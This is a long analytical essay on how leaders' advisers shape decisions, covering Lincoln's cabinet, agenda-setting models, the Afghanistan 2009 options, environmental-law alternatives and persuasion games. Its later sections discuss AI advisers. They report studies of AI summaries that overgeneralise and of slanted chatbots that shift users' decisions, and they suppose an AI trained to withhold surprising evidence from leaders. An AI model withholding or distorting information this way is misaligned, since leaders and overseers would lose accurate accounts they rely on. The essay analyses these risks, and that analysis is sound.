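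The historian Matthew Pinsker sees the same crisis as a near disaster caused by Lincoln's choice of cabinet. Lincoln told a friend at the time that they were "on the brink of destruction". In *The Myth of 'Rivals'*, Pinsker points out that three of the four rivals left during Lincoln's first term. Lincoln removed Cameron, who was corrupt and inept, and the House of Representatives later censured him. Chase kept trying to replace Lincoln as the party's candidate, and Lincoln let him go in 1864 after securing the nomination himself. Bates felt out of place and resigned. Seward stayed, but he had tried to take command of policy during the Fort Sumter crisis in 1861. Lincoln's old friends also resented losing posts to his opponents.

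Goodwin and Pinsker agree on most of these facts but disagree about how much credit the rivalry deserves. The rivals seem to have given Lincoln a coalition more than advice, since each kept a wing of a new and divided party attached to the government. Lincoln didn't ask the cabinet to debate the largest question, emancipation. In July 1862 he told them he had decided to issue a proclamation, and Seward, one of the rivals, persuaded him to wait for a military victory so that it would not look desperate.

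Pinsker also quotes Lincoln's aide John Hay, who wrote in the summer of 1863 that Lincoln ruled the cabinet with "tyrannous authority". By then, Lincoln's control came largely from his own willingness to overrule people. Having rivals in the cabinet only made that easier in one respect, because no faction wanted another to take over.

### Formalistic, competitive and collegial advice

Richard Tanner Johnson's 1974 book *Managing the White House* compared six presidents, from Roosevelt to Nixon, and sorted their methods into three types. Kirkus Reviews describes the formalistic type as a hierarchy that funnels information upwards for "reasoned discussion of prepared briefs".

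| Model | How advice reaches the president | Example | What it asks of the president | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Staff prepare briefs and pass them up a hierarchy | Eisenhower | Trust in the staff's judgement of what matters | Staff drop options and disagreements on the way up |
| Competitive | Advisers with overlapping duties compete to supply it | Roosevelt | Time, independent sources and a tolerance for quarrels | Slow decisions and infighting |
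| Collegial | The president and a small team work on the problem together | Kennedy | Skill at holding a team together while keeping its members frank | Members grow close and stop objecting |

According to Dickinson and Yuen's *Decisionmaking in the White House* (2013), Johnson thought each model had its own strengths and weaknesses and ranked none above the others. Most presidents since then have nevertheless adopted some version of the formalistic model, which takes the least of their time.

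Barack Obama illustrates the pull towards hierarchy. He praised Goodwin's book as a candidate and brought Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden, who had both run against him, into his administration. But according to Good Authority, he still had to demand better information himself on Afghanistan and the bank rescues. An aide said he was frustrated by the internal friction and disliked confrontation, and by 2011 observers described his national security team as a "corps of consensus".

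### Why leaders prefer loyal advisers

Presidents have increasingly taken advice from their own staff rather than from cabinet members with independent standing. According to Hess and Pfiffner, the White House staff grew from about forty generalists under Roosevelt to an office of about 450 because presidents wanted quick answers from people they trusted implicitly. Economists and political scientists have built several models of why a leader might rationally pass over a more able adviser.

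In Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model of dictators and their viziers (2011), a plotter offers the vizier, the ruler's chief adviser, a reward for betraying the ruler, and the plot may or may not be strong enough to succeed. Suppose half of all plots are strong, and the vizier gains 100 by joining a successful plot and loses 150 by joining a failed one. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones expects to lose 25 by joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier whose judgement is right 80% of the time expects to gain 50 (80 − 30) by joining a plot that looks strong. The ruler therefore has to pay the abler vizier more to keep him loyal, and a weak ruler, who faces more plots, may prefer a mediocre one.

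Advisers in a democracy rarely betray a leader on that scale. More often, they withhold information. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) models an agency that can disclose or withhold evidence but not falsify it. The leader wants policy to fit the facts, while the agency is rewarded for disclosing but prefers policy to stay closer to the status quo. The leader moves policy further in response to evidence from a more competent agency, so such an agency has more to lose by revealing something surprising.

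The paper's formulas show how large this effect can be. In one example, the agency always prefers the status quo, the reward is 1, and the leader's average squared error is scaled to equal 1 without advice. If the agency disclosed everything, it would cut the error to 0.5 with evidence as noisy as the world is uncertain, and to 0.2 with evidence four times as precise. But the agency with the noisier evidence discloses only about 84% of the time and the one with the better evidence about 74%, and both withhold the most surprising findings. The leader's error is therefore about 0.79 with either agency.

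A higher reward reduces the problem, and an agency whose aims are close enough to the leader's always discloses. The result also depends on what the agency wants. If it always wanted a slightly higher figure than the leader, a more competent agency would instead reveal more. Ordering agencies to disclose everything doesn't necessarily help, because a competent agency that dislikes change may then decide not to investigate.

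*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser with poorer information, a better-informed rival whose aims differ from hers, or both. She is trying to estimate a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a city's bridges that need repair. Each adviser privately sees one piece of evidence suggesting that the number is higher or lower.

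Suppose the better-informed adviser wants the leader's estimate to be 0.11 too high. If she consults only him, a false report would raise it by 0.25, overshooting his target by 0.14. Telling the truth leaves it only 0.11 below his target, so he is honest. If she adds a second adviser with equally good evidence, she gives each report less weight, and a lie raises her estimate by only 0.2. That overshoots his target by 0.09, which is less than 0.11, so he does better by lying.

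The leader therefore consults both advisers at first, but as the informed adviser's aims move away from hers, she drops the loyal adviser to keep the informed one honest. When the informed adviser's aims are so distant that he would lie even as her only adviser, she drops him and brings back the loyal one.

Migrow and colleagues cite Obama's decision to keep George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, as an example of a leader keeping an informed adviser, and Jimmy Carter's reliance on friends from Georgia as an example of falling back on loyalists. Their cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The case of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, fits badly because they describe him as having no policy experience, although he had spent several years advising Britain's education secretary.

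The model also assumes that lying carries no penalty. Roosevelt's aide took care because Roosevelt might catch him out, and Migrow and colleagues suspect that advisers who compete for a reputation would be more truthful when advising alongside others. Opposing aims can also keep advisers honest when the leader's goals lie between theirs, an idea that the convex-hull condition makes precise, but they don't do so in this model. A second adviser is therefore most useful when the leader can check what both have told her and punish the dishonest one.

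Choosing loyal people does not guarantee control either. The Nixon aides who sabotaged his opponents in 1972 and the Reagan aides who sold arms to Iran were devoted to their presidents. Hess and Pfiffner warn that a large personal staff may do what it imagines is in the president's interest, with no rival department watching closely enough to report it to the president.

### Whose advice prevails

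Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was by matching biographies to surveys of foreign policy elites, so they did not have to infer people's views from the decisions they wanted to explain. They counted the decisions to threaten or use force against adversaries, or to be hostile to them in some other way.

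Decisions were more hostile when hawkish advisers spoke more. Moving from the least to the most hawkish mix of advisers raised the predicted number of hostile decisions per meeting from 0.14 to 0.42. The same change in the president's own hawkishness raised it only from 0.26 to 0.28. Advisers swayed experienced presidents as much as inexperienced ones.

Presidents appear to do very badly on the test of whether a different leader would have decided otherwise, but the study covers only eight presidents, and a biography is a crude guide to what somebody like Nixon believed. Advisers can also influence a president without taking away his control. In a sample of the meetings, presidents asked for information or opinions in about a third of their contributions, and participants disagreed in 64% of meetings. A president who hears both sides and finds the hawks more convincing has made a choice,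 but one who hears mostly hawks may not have, and the records can't always be used to tell which happened.

Presidents probably did not cause the pattern by appointing people who thought like them, because hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. But some presidents did control who took part in discussions. Lyndon Johnson shut his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of the Vietnam discussions in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

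A leader who appoints equal numbers of hawks and doves may still get unbalanced advice, because the hawks may have more influence. *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, summarises research by Robert Schub and three others. It reports that hawkish advisers had more influence because others deferred to them, especially conservative leaders. Advisers who prepared more for meetings also had more influence, but they were different people from the hawks. Experience and social connections did not increase influence.

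Advisers can also influence a leader without persuading anyone. A defence secretary who opposes a war can leak, resign or criticise it in public. Malis (2023), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, compares this power to a fire alarm because it gives voters information about a decision they could not judge for themselves. The leader can dismiss the secretary at any time, but the dismissal may also alert voters.

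### When rivals cannot agree

Too much disagreement can also make a leader lose control. The political scientists Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne call this problem polythink, the opposite extreme from groupthink. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, they define it as a condition in which a group's members hold so many conflicting views that they cannot agree on the problem or its solution. Members leak information to undermine one another, present the same facts in opposite ways and confuse the leader. The group may then settle for an option nobody objects to, or do nothing.

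Their example of a compromise is Obama's 2009 plan to withdraw from Iraq. He had promised to withdraw combat troops in 16 months, the military wanted 23, and he chose 19. Their example of paralysis is his early policy on Iran. He had promised engagement, but his advisers disagreed about when to talk, with whom and about what, so the administration kept the existing policy of containment.

The Iran case raises more serious doubts about a leader's control. Nobody chose containment on its merits, and a different president with an equally divided team might well have ended up with the same policy. The Iraq timetable looks more like an ordinary decision, because Obama knew what each side wanted and could have picked either date.

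Polythink can also narrow the list of options. A leader may discard several options early to make an unwieldy argument manageable, then refuse to reconsider them for fear of restarting the argument.

Polythink is easier to apply to past cases than to test. Mintz and Wayne accept that it shares symptoms with groupthink, including a limited review of options, and they classify cases by reading accounts of how the groups behaved. Their advice is still sensible. They recommend a team that agrees on the overall goal but disagrees about how to reach it, and they credit George W. Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq in 2007 to a process that reconciled conflicting views. Lincoln's cabinet fits this advice only in part, because its members largely agreed on saving the Union but disagreed about who should be president.

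### What AI advisers have in place of a career

Human rivals check one another because they have something to gain or lose. An AI system has no career to advance, but its maker would profit if a leader came to trust it over a competitor's system. The maker does not normally see the leader's conversations, though, so it cannot point out a rival system's mistakes in them. The profit also goes to the maker of the system the leader likes using, which may be the most agreeable one.

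Roosevelt's trick of knowing the answer in advance would work only in part with AI advisers. A leader who asks two systems the same question can catch an error in one, but the system that made it will not be more careful next time, as the aide was, unless its maker learns of the error and retrains it. She also learns less from comparing the answers if both systems have read the same file. Ickes and Hopkins had separate staffs and contacts around the country. An aide could imitate that by giving each AI system access to a different department's records, so that each could report facts the others had no access to.

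AI systems have no constituencies. Seward brought Lincoln the support of a wing of the Republican Party, but no chatbot can deliver the votes of a region or the cooperation of an army. The companies that make AI systems answer to investors and home governments, but neither would bring a leader any support.

An AI system cannot threaten to resign as a cabinet member can. It may refuse a request, but the leader can rephrase it or open another chatbot, and the public never hears of the refusal. The system's maker could attract attention by withdrawing its service in protest, but it would be objecting to how the leader used the system and probably would not know what advice she had rejected.

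AI advisers could still have considerable influence. The meeting records suggest that advisers affected decisions through what they told the president, whatever threats lay behind it, and the advisers who prepared most had more influence than others. An AI system can read all the relevant material before every meeting. It could therefore influence a leader as much as a cabinet member does, but it would lack the independence that makes a cabinet member useful as a rival.

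The models of loyalty apply less neatly to AI advisers. A vizier can sell his services to a plotter, but an AI system's loyalty to its supervisor depends on its training and on who controls it. The agency that hides surprising evidence has a closer parallel in AI. If developers train a system to be guarded whenever an answer might lead to drastic action, it may withhold the most from the leader most likely to act on its answers.

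Leaders would find it harder to resist preferring agreeable advisers if those advisers were AIs. Lincoln put up with Chase for more than three years, partly because dismissing him would have angered Chase's supporters. A leader who tires of a disagreeable AI adviser can stop consulting it without anyone outside the room finding out.

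## Who writes the options

A prime minister can fill her cabinet with rivals and still depend on whoever draws up the list of options they debate. That person can steer her decision by leaving options out, even without knowing more than she does or misleading her.

### The agenda-setter's advantage

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's (1978) *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which studies local referendums on school budgets. Officials alone can propose a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget set by law takes effect.

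The same logic applies to a single leader. Suppose she must set a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. She wants 50, and she dislikes any other outcome in proportion to its distance from 50. The status quo is 20, and her only adviser wants 90. If he proposes 90, she will refuse, because 90 is 40 points from what she wants and the status quo is only 30 points away. But 80 is as far from 50 as 20 is, so she has no reason to refuse it, and he proposes 80. She knows everything he knows and can refuse any proposal, yet she ends up no better off than if he had proposed nothing.

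She will accept anything up to as far above 50 as the status quo is below it, so the most he can get is 100 minus the status quo. If the status quo is 40, he can get only 60. If it is 10, he can get the 90 he wants. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, the worse the status quo, the greater the setter's threat. In one of their examples, a highway department has to demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would choose the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. They also suspected that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their budgets from scratch, could raise spending. A legislature that can't bear to lose a programme will accept an inflated budget if the alternative is nothing.

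In the model, everyone knows how good or bad the status quo is, but a real leader often learns this from the people who write her options. If the adviser convinces her that the status quo is at 10 when it is really at 20, she will accept 90, which is worse for her than doing nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal left open what would happen if several setters competed. Suppose a leader wants 50, one adviser wants 10, the other wants 90, and each adviser can revise his offer after seeing the other's. If the second offers 80, the first can beat him with 21, which is closer to 50. The second can then win with 78. Each would rather move a little closer to 50 than lose to the other, so they keep moving until both offer 50.

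Now suppose the advisers want 70 and 90. The first offers 70. The second could beat that only with a figure closer to 50, such as 69, which he likes even less than 70, so he doesn't try. The leader gets 70. Adding ten advisers who want something between 70 and 100 wouldn't change that, but adding one who wants 45 would bring her to 50.

So the number of options matters much less than whether they come from both sides of what the leader wants. The advisers on each side must also want the leader to choose their option. An aide who adds an option at 5 just to make the list look balanced won't improve it when the leader objects, so the adviser offering 80 is under no pressure to make a better offer.

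Rivals can also undo the effect by making a deal. If the defence minister keeps quiet about pensions and the welfare minister keeps quiet about defence, each becomes the only setter on his own subject, and the leader can end up with 80 on both.

### The middle option

Henry Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, that a government department forced to present options will typically put the one it prefers between two absurd ones. He said a president who knew nothing could satisfy his departments by "blindly choosing Option Two" every time.

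Kissinger's own solution gave him the departments' power to bracket a favourite option. According to The New York Review of Books, Morton Halperin, a young Pentagon official, designed Nixon's new system to give the president a real choice, because he had seen how hard it was to get critical views on Vietnam to Lyndon Johnson. But the plan also let Kissinger define the alternatives.

Officials also use the middle option to avoid conflict among themselves. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks*, in The National Interest, cites Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts's history of Vietnam policy, which describes how an option between two extremes could placate both hawks and doves. In November 1964 a working group offered three courses: carry on as before (A), bomb North Vietnam hard and at once (B), or raise the pressure step by step (C). The bombing that Johnson began the following year was close to C.

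Psychologists have found that people tend to choose the middle option even when nobody is manipulating them, a tendency they call the compromise effect. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and they split evenly. When the researchers added a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 one, which was now in the middle, and 22% chose the cheapest.

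A decoy works differently. It is clearly worse than one of the other options, which makes that option look better. Dan Ariely offered 100 students a choice between an online subscription to *The Economist* for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125, and 68 chose the cheaper one. When he offered another 100 students the same two choices plus a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose print alone, but 84 chose the print and online subscription.

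Decoys often fail. When Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried 91 times to produce the effect in 2014, only 11 attempts clearly succeeded. Shane Frederick and colleagues found in the same year that it largely disappeared when people saw pictures or sampled the products instead of reading lists of numbers. Leaders may still be swayed, because their briefing papers often contain such lists, of costs, troop numbers and percentages. In the 1990s Kaisa Herne, a Finnish political scientist, found both the decoy effect and the compromise effect in choices between hypothetical public policies.

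Adding a similar option can also make people put off a decision. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors in 1995 about a patient with arthritis who was about to see a surgeon. When the doctors could try one more drug first, 53% prescribed nothing new, compared with 72% when they could choose between two similar drugs.

These experiments show a limit of the agenda-setter model, which assumes that the leader knows she wants 50. If the list of options affects what she wants, the adviser may be able to get her to accept more than 80.

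### Afghanistan, 2009

Barack Obama spent the autumn of 2009 deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan, where about 68,000 Americans were already serving. According to Woodward, in *Obama's Wars*, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented four options on 11 November, two months into the review:

| Extra troops | Purpose | What the military leaders thought of it |
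|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | Full counterinsurgency, protecting most of the population | Impossible, because the troops were not available |
| 40,000 | Counterinsurgency in the main population centres | The best option, and the commander's request |
| 30,000 to 35,000 | The same plan, with the last brigade left for a decision in December 2010 | Acceptable, with more risk |
| 20,000 | Disrupting the Taliban and training Afghan forces | Unable to achieve the mission |

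Obama pointed out that two of the four were unrealistic and that the other two were nearly the same. "You have essentially given me one option," he said. Mullen replied that the chiefs had tried to present a range but believed the commander's option was best. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, conceded that they owed the president another option, but Woodward reports that Obama never received it.

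The option of 20,000 was the only one well below the military's figure, so its treatment matters most. Vice President Joe Biden had asked for it, and General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, had worked it up, but Mullen presented it, without much enthusiasm. General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in the region, argued that large infantry units couldn't do the job it required, and cited a war game. He may well have been right about infantry brigades, but Woodward calls his use of the war game highly misleading, since the game had consisted mostly of discussion. Woodward writes that the only two people who might have explained this, Cartwright and the director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, were not at the meeting. Obama accepted the argument. Biden, who had questioned the generals' aims at the meeting, later told him that the claims about the war game were false.

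By late September, Obama had also ruled out leaving Afghanistan, so none of the options called for fewer troops than were already there.

The generals had honest reasons for writing the options as they did. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, explain that military planners expect the president to state the goal first. The planners then need weeks to work out how to reach it and to find the units, transport and supplies, and a plan that skips this work may turn out to be impossible. When time is short, they develop one preferred course in detail and add thinner "high" and "low" variants. Presidents, however, want to see the options and their costs before they settle on a goal, so each side waits for the other. Commanders also tend to ask for more troops than the minimum because they are responsible for the consequences of asking for too few.

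General Martin Dempsey, who succeeded Mullen, described the habit in a remark quoted in *Preparing Senior Officers and Their Counterparts for Interagency National Security Decisionmaking* (Collins, 2020). Officers prepare high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk courses of action, he said, and then "We pick the middle risk option and execute". Officers learn this method early in their careers, so they can produce Kissinger's Option Two without scheming.

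Obama also bears some of the blame. Small Wars Journal argued that a president who takes military advice only from believers in large-scale counterinsurgency should expect every option to call for it.

Woodward relies heavily on interviews with people who had an interest in how the story came out, and he reconstructs conversations from their memories. But the main complaint rests on more than one scene. Davidson and colleagues also describe an earlier meeting where Obama told the chiefs he had one option framed as three.

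Obama eventually approved 30,000 troops, which was inside the range he had dismissed as a variant of the military's plan, but he changed the plan in ways the military had not offered. The original schedule took 15 months to deploy the troops and kept more than 68,000 in Afghanistan for about six years. Obama insisted on sending them faster and starting to bring them home in July 2011. He then dictated a five-page order so that nobody could reinterpret the decision. A president with more sympathy for the generals would probably have approved 40,000 with no date for withdrawal, so the decision did depend on who was president. Obama kept some control by doing his staff's work himself, which a president rarely has time to do, and he told Woodward that he had been more involved than was probably typical. Gates, whose memoir is highly critical of Obama's distrust of the military, still thought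 Obama's main decisions on Afghanistan were right, according to The Independent's *Barack Obama and Afghanistan*.

Dempsey later produced a better set of options. In 2013 he wrote a short public letter to the Senate that described five ways to use force in Syria, each with a different goal and its own costs and risks. The letter disappointed people who hoped for an easy answer, but they could tell the options apart.

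### Options required by law

For half a century, the United States has tried to use the law to make officials consider real alternatives. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed study, including alternatives to the proposal, before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In regulations issued in 1978, a White House council called the discussion of alternatives "the heart" of the study and required agencies to include the option of doing nothing.

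Courts gave some force to the duty to discuss alternatives. In 1972 the Interior Department planned to sell oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton*, a federal appeals court told the department that its study had to discuss even alternatives it had no power to adopt, such as ending limits on oil imports. The president and Congress, who did have that power, would also read the study. The court added that agencies could leave out remote and speculative ideas.

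One way agencies complied without putting their own plan at risk was to define the goal so narrowly that only that plan could meet it. When the Army Corps of Engineers studied a new reservoir for the town of Marion, Illinois, and a neighbouring water district, it assumed that both had to draw on a single source. In 1997, in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers*, an appeals court rejected the study because the Corps had never considered whether two sources would work. The court warned against letting an agency "contrive a purpose so slender" that it excludes competing alternatives.

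In 1991 a different appeals court was more tolerant. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, it accepted a study of an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, that examined only two options in detail: approving the expansion and doing nothing. The court reasoned that the aim was to help Toledo, so the study did not need to examine airports elsewhere.

Another way was to write near-duplicate options. In 1999, in a case brought by the Muckleshoot tribe, a court threw out a Forest Service study of a land swap with the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The study had compared doing nothing with two almost identical versions of the swap. The Pentagon later offered Obama similarly close options of 40,000 troops and nearly 40,000.

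The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the law still lets an agency choose the most damaging option once it has properly studied the alternatives. Under the act, outsiders can propose an option, and a judge can send the study back if the agency ignores a reasonable one.

Congress and the courts have recently weakened that check. A 2023 law wrote the phrase "reasonable range of alternatives" into the act, but restricted the range to options that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose. It also limited most full studies to 150 pages and two years, and let the company or body proposing a project write the study under the agency's supervision. The applicant can therefore set the agenda by writing the list of alternatives to its own project.

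In 2025 the White House council withdrew its regulations, leaving each agency to write its own procedures. In May of that year the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute about the indirect effects of a railway in Utah. The case did not concern alternatives to the railway, but the Court told judges to defer to agencies on how far a study should go, as long as their choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Courts are now less likely to make an agency redo a thin set of options.

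### AI systems that condense the advice

A leader who consults several AI advisers will soon have too much to read. Four systems can each produce twenty good pages in a few minutes, and the obvious remedy is to have a fifth reduce the eighty pages to one. The fifth system then sets the agenda, even if nobody intended it to, because it decides which options the leader sees, in what order and in what words.

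Suppose competition has moved two AI advisers' offers from 10 and 90 to near 50, as in the model. If the summary describes one offer as the mainstream view and drops the other as an outlier, the competition has done the leader little good. The summarizing system can cause this without having an opinion of its own. It may merge two proposals because their wording is similar, or cut the caveat that was the only difference between them.

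Researchers have measured some of these habits. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries from ten AI models with the original texts. Many turned a cautious finding about one group of patients into a general claim. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human experts' summaries to contain such claims, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Abeer Alessa and colleagues, in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), found that models changed the tone of the original in about 22% of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in about 6%. If a model gives extra weight to whatever comes first, the order in which an aide pastes in the advisers' briefs can affect the summary.

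Newer models probably summarise more faithfully, but errors still matter because people follow what they read, especially when it comes with a recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates to interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the system strongly favoured one group, they chose that group up to about 90% of the time, even though they had the candidates' résumés and could have ignored the advice.

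A chatbot's slant can sway a decision even when no option is marked as recommended. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans play a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, welfare and veterans' services. Participants proposed a division, discussed it with a chatbot that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, and then made a final decision. Those who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

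AI drafting has a similar effect on the person whose name is on the text. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had more than 2,500 people write about subjects such as the death penalty with AI suggestions that leaned one way. Their opinions shifted in the same direction, and warning them about the bias did not prevent it. A minister who drafts her instructions with an AI system may therefore change what she wants before she sees any options.

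None of these participants was a head of government, and most had little at stake. A leader with strong views and a hostile opposition may be harder to influence, but she also has less time to compare a summary with the original papers.

Dropped options are easier to detect in an AI summary than in a human aide's. An aide can quietly drop an option and leave little trace, but an official can keep the original briefs, rerun an AI summary with them in a different order and see whether the list of options changes. The official can also ask each AI adviser to check the summary of its own proposal, as Cutler asked the Solarium teams to do in 1953.

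### Designing a set of options

If one office writes every option, it will usually work hardest on the one it likes. Biden's option in 2009, the hybrid plan, had its own author but still reached Obama through people who opposed it, so separate authorship isn't enough on its own. Whoever writes an option should also present it and be able to revise it after hearing the objections. This is easy with AI advisers. An aide can tell one system to write the best plan that spends less than now and another to write the best plan that spends more, then give the leader a page from each in its own words. The leader must still have a rough idea of what she wants, or the aide can't tell whether the plans lie on both sides of it.

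A leader who writes down her criteria before she sees the options is harder to steer with a cleverly chosen list. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this idea in 2005 by asking people to choose a police chief. Participants tended to decide that whichever qualities the male candidate had were the important ones. The bias disappeared when they had to rank the qualities before learning about the candidates.

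Choosing a war strategy is harder, because leaders partly learn what they want by seeing what is possible. Dempsey thought an elected official would almost never start with a well-defined objective. A reasonable compromise is for the leader to write her criteria first and change them freely, but record each change and the reason for it. If her criteria change only after she reads one adviser's paper, she should ask why.

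Removing the label "recommended" would have helped the participants in Wilson's experiment, but an author could still put the favourite in the middle or describe it more warmly. Shuffling the order would only partly solve this. Removing the label also discards the evidence that a good adviser's sincere opinion provides.

The leader can keep the evidence by ranking the options herself before she sees the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that having to think before seeing an AI system's advice, for instance by making their own decision, made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Participants liked these versions of the system least, so a busy leader may well skip the step.

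In the model, giving outsiders the right to add an option does more than any change in presentation. One extra adviser on the neglected side moves the leader from 80 to 50. George W. Bush did something like this in 2006, when most of his senior officers opposed sending more troops to Iraq. Collins writes that Bush sought military advice from outside the chain of command and chose a plan his formal advisers hadn't put forward. The custodian in Alexander George's system had the same duty to find a spokesman for an unpopular option.

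The right is useful only if somebody has the knowledge and motive to use it. Environmental groups had both, as well as lawyers. An outsider who learns of a secret military decision after the leader has made it lacks the time and information to use the right. AI advisers could partly make up for this by drafting a missing option overnight, if someone with access notices the omission.

**A leader can send the whole set of options back.** Obama did this on 11 November but gained little, because the same people had to write the next set. A leader also can't do it freely when the status quo is bad and getting worse. In the model, a leader who rejects 80 gets 20 until the next offer arrives, and an adviser who knows the leader can't live with 20 for long will offer 80 again. The power is more useful if the leader can give the job to someone else and has a tolerable way to wait. Advisers who say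 there is no time for another set may be right, as they sometimes are in a war, so the leader should ask somebody who didn't write the options for evidence of the deadline.

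## What rival advisers reveal: the theory

In the agenda-setter model, the leader knows everything her adviser knows, yet the adviser still gets most of what he wants. Real advisers usually have a further advantage, because they know things the leader doesn't and can choose what to tell her. Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether adding a rival adviser brings this information out. Much depends on whether the leader can check what her advisers tell her.

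### Advice that can be checked

An audited account or a satellite photograph is hard to fake, but an adviser can withhold it. Economists call a situation like this a persuasion game. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. Even if the chart is accurate, a buyer should ask about the competitors missing from it.

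Suppose a president has to judge whether a neighbour's army is about to attack or is only on exercise, and the two are equally likely. Any adviser who investigates has a 60% chance of finding proof of the truth, and he hides the proof if he dislikes what it shows. The president asks a hawk, who wants her to believe that an attack is coming.

If an attack is coming, the hawk finds proof 60% of the time and shows it to the president. The rest of the time he has nothing to show. A credulous president learns nothing from his silence and guesses at random, so she is right in 80% of these cases. If the army is only exercising, the hawk never shows her anything, and her guess is right half the time. Overall she is right 65% of the time. If she also asks a dove, who hides proof of an attack and shows proof of an exercise, she is right 80% of the time, because each kind of proof now has an adviser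 willing to show it to her.

A sceptical president with only the hawk to advise her judges correctly 80% of the time. She reasons that a hawk with proof of an attack would have shown it, so when he is silent she bets on an exercise. She is right whenever the army is exercising and 60% of the time when it is attacking. Adding the dove doesn't improve her accuracy, because the chance that both advisers are silent is the same whether the army is attacking or exercising.

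Milgrom and Roberts (1985) argued in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that rivalry among advisers can substitute for a leader's sophistication. A sophisticated leader who knows her advisers' preferences may not need them to compete. Competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated leader unless the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The same arithmetic has a less familiar consequence. Suppose the president asks two hawks, who search separately:

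| President | One hawk | A hawk and a dove | Two hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 65% | 80% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 80% | 92% |

The sceptic does best with two advisers who share a bias, such as two hawks. If an attack were coming, there would be only a 16% chance that both hawks had missed the proof, so their joint silence is strong evidence against an attack. Balanced advice is most valuable to leaders who take what they hear at face value.

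Scepticism works only if the president knows which way her adviser leans. If she mistakes a dove for a hawk, she reads his silence as a sign of a military exercise when he may be hiding proof of an attack, and she is right only half the time. She can usually guess how a general leans, but she may have no idea how an AI system leans on a particular question. With an opposed pair she doesn't need to know, although somebody still has to find two systems that are opposed.

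### Advice that cannot be checked

An adviser often cannot prove what he says. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case, now known as cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose a prime minister has to order vaccine. The country could need anything from 0 to 100,000 doses, with every figure equally likely. Her chief medical officer knows the exact need but can't prove it, and he always wants her to order 10,000 doses more than the country needs. If she believed him, he would add 10,000 to the true figure. If she subtracted 10,000 from whatever he said, he would add 20,000.

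He can therefore be credible only when he is vague. With these numbers, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the need is above or below 30,000 doses, and she then orders 65,000 or 15,000, the middle of each range. When the need is exactly 30,000, he wants 40,000, which is equally far from both orders. When the need is lower he prefers the smaller order, and when it is higher he prefers the larger one, so he has no reason to lie. His report cuts her typical error (the root mean square) from about 29,000 doses to about 18,000. If he wanted 25,000 extra doses or more, he could tell her nothing credible.

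She would do better to let him place the order, since she would then be wrong by only 10,000 every time. Wouter Dessein made the general point in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a leader often does better to hand the decision to an adviser who is only mildly biased than to try to interpret his advice. This is another reason ratifying can be sensible.

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether a decision maker should consult a second expert after hearing from the first. They found that consulting both never helps when the experts are biased in the same direction and always helps when they are biased in opposite directions.

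In the vaccine example, an opponent can keep the medical officer honest. A treasury official also knows how many doses are needed and always wants to buy 10,000 fewer. Once the medical officer has named a figure, the official may propose a lower one. The prime minister accepts the lower figure only if, had the medical officer been telling the truth, the official would have gained nothing by proposing it.

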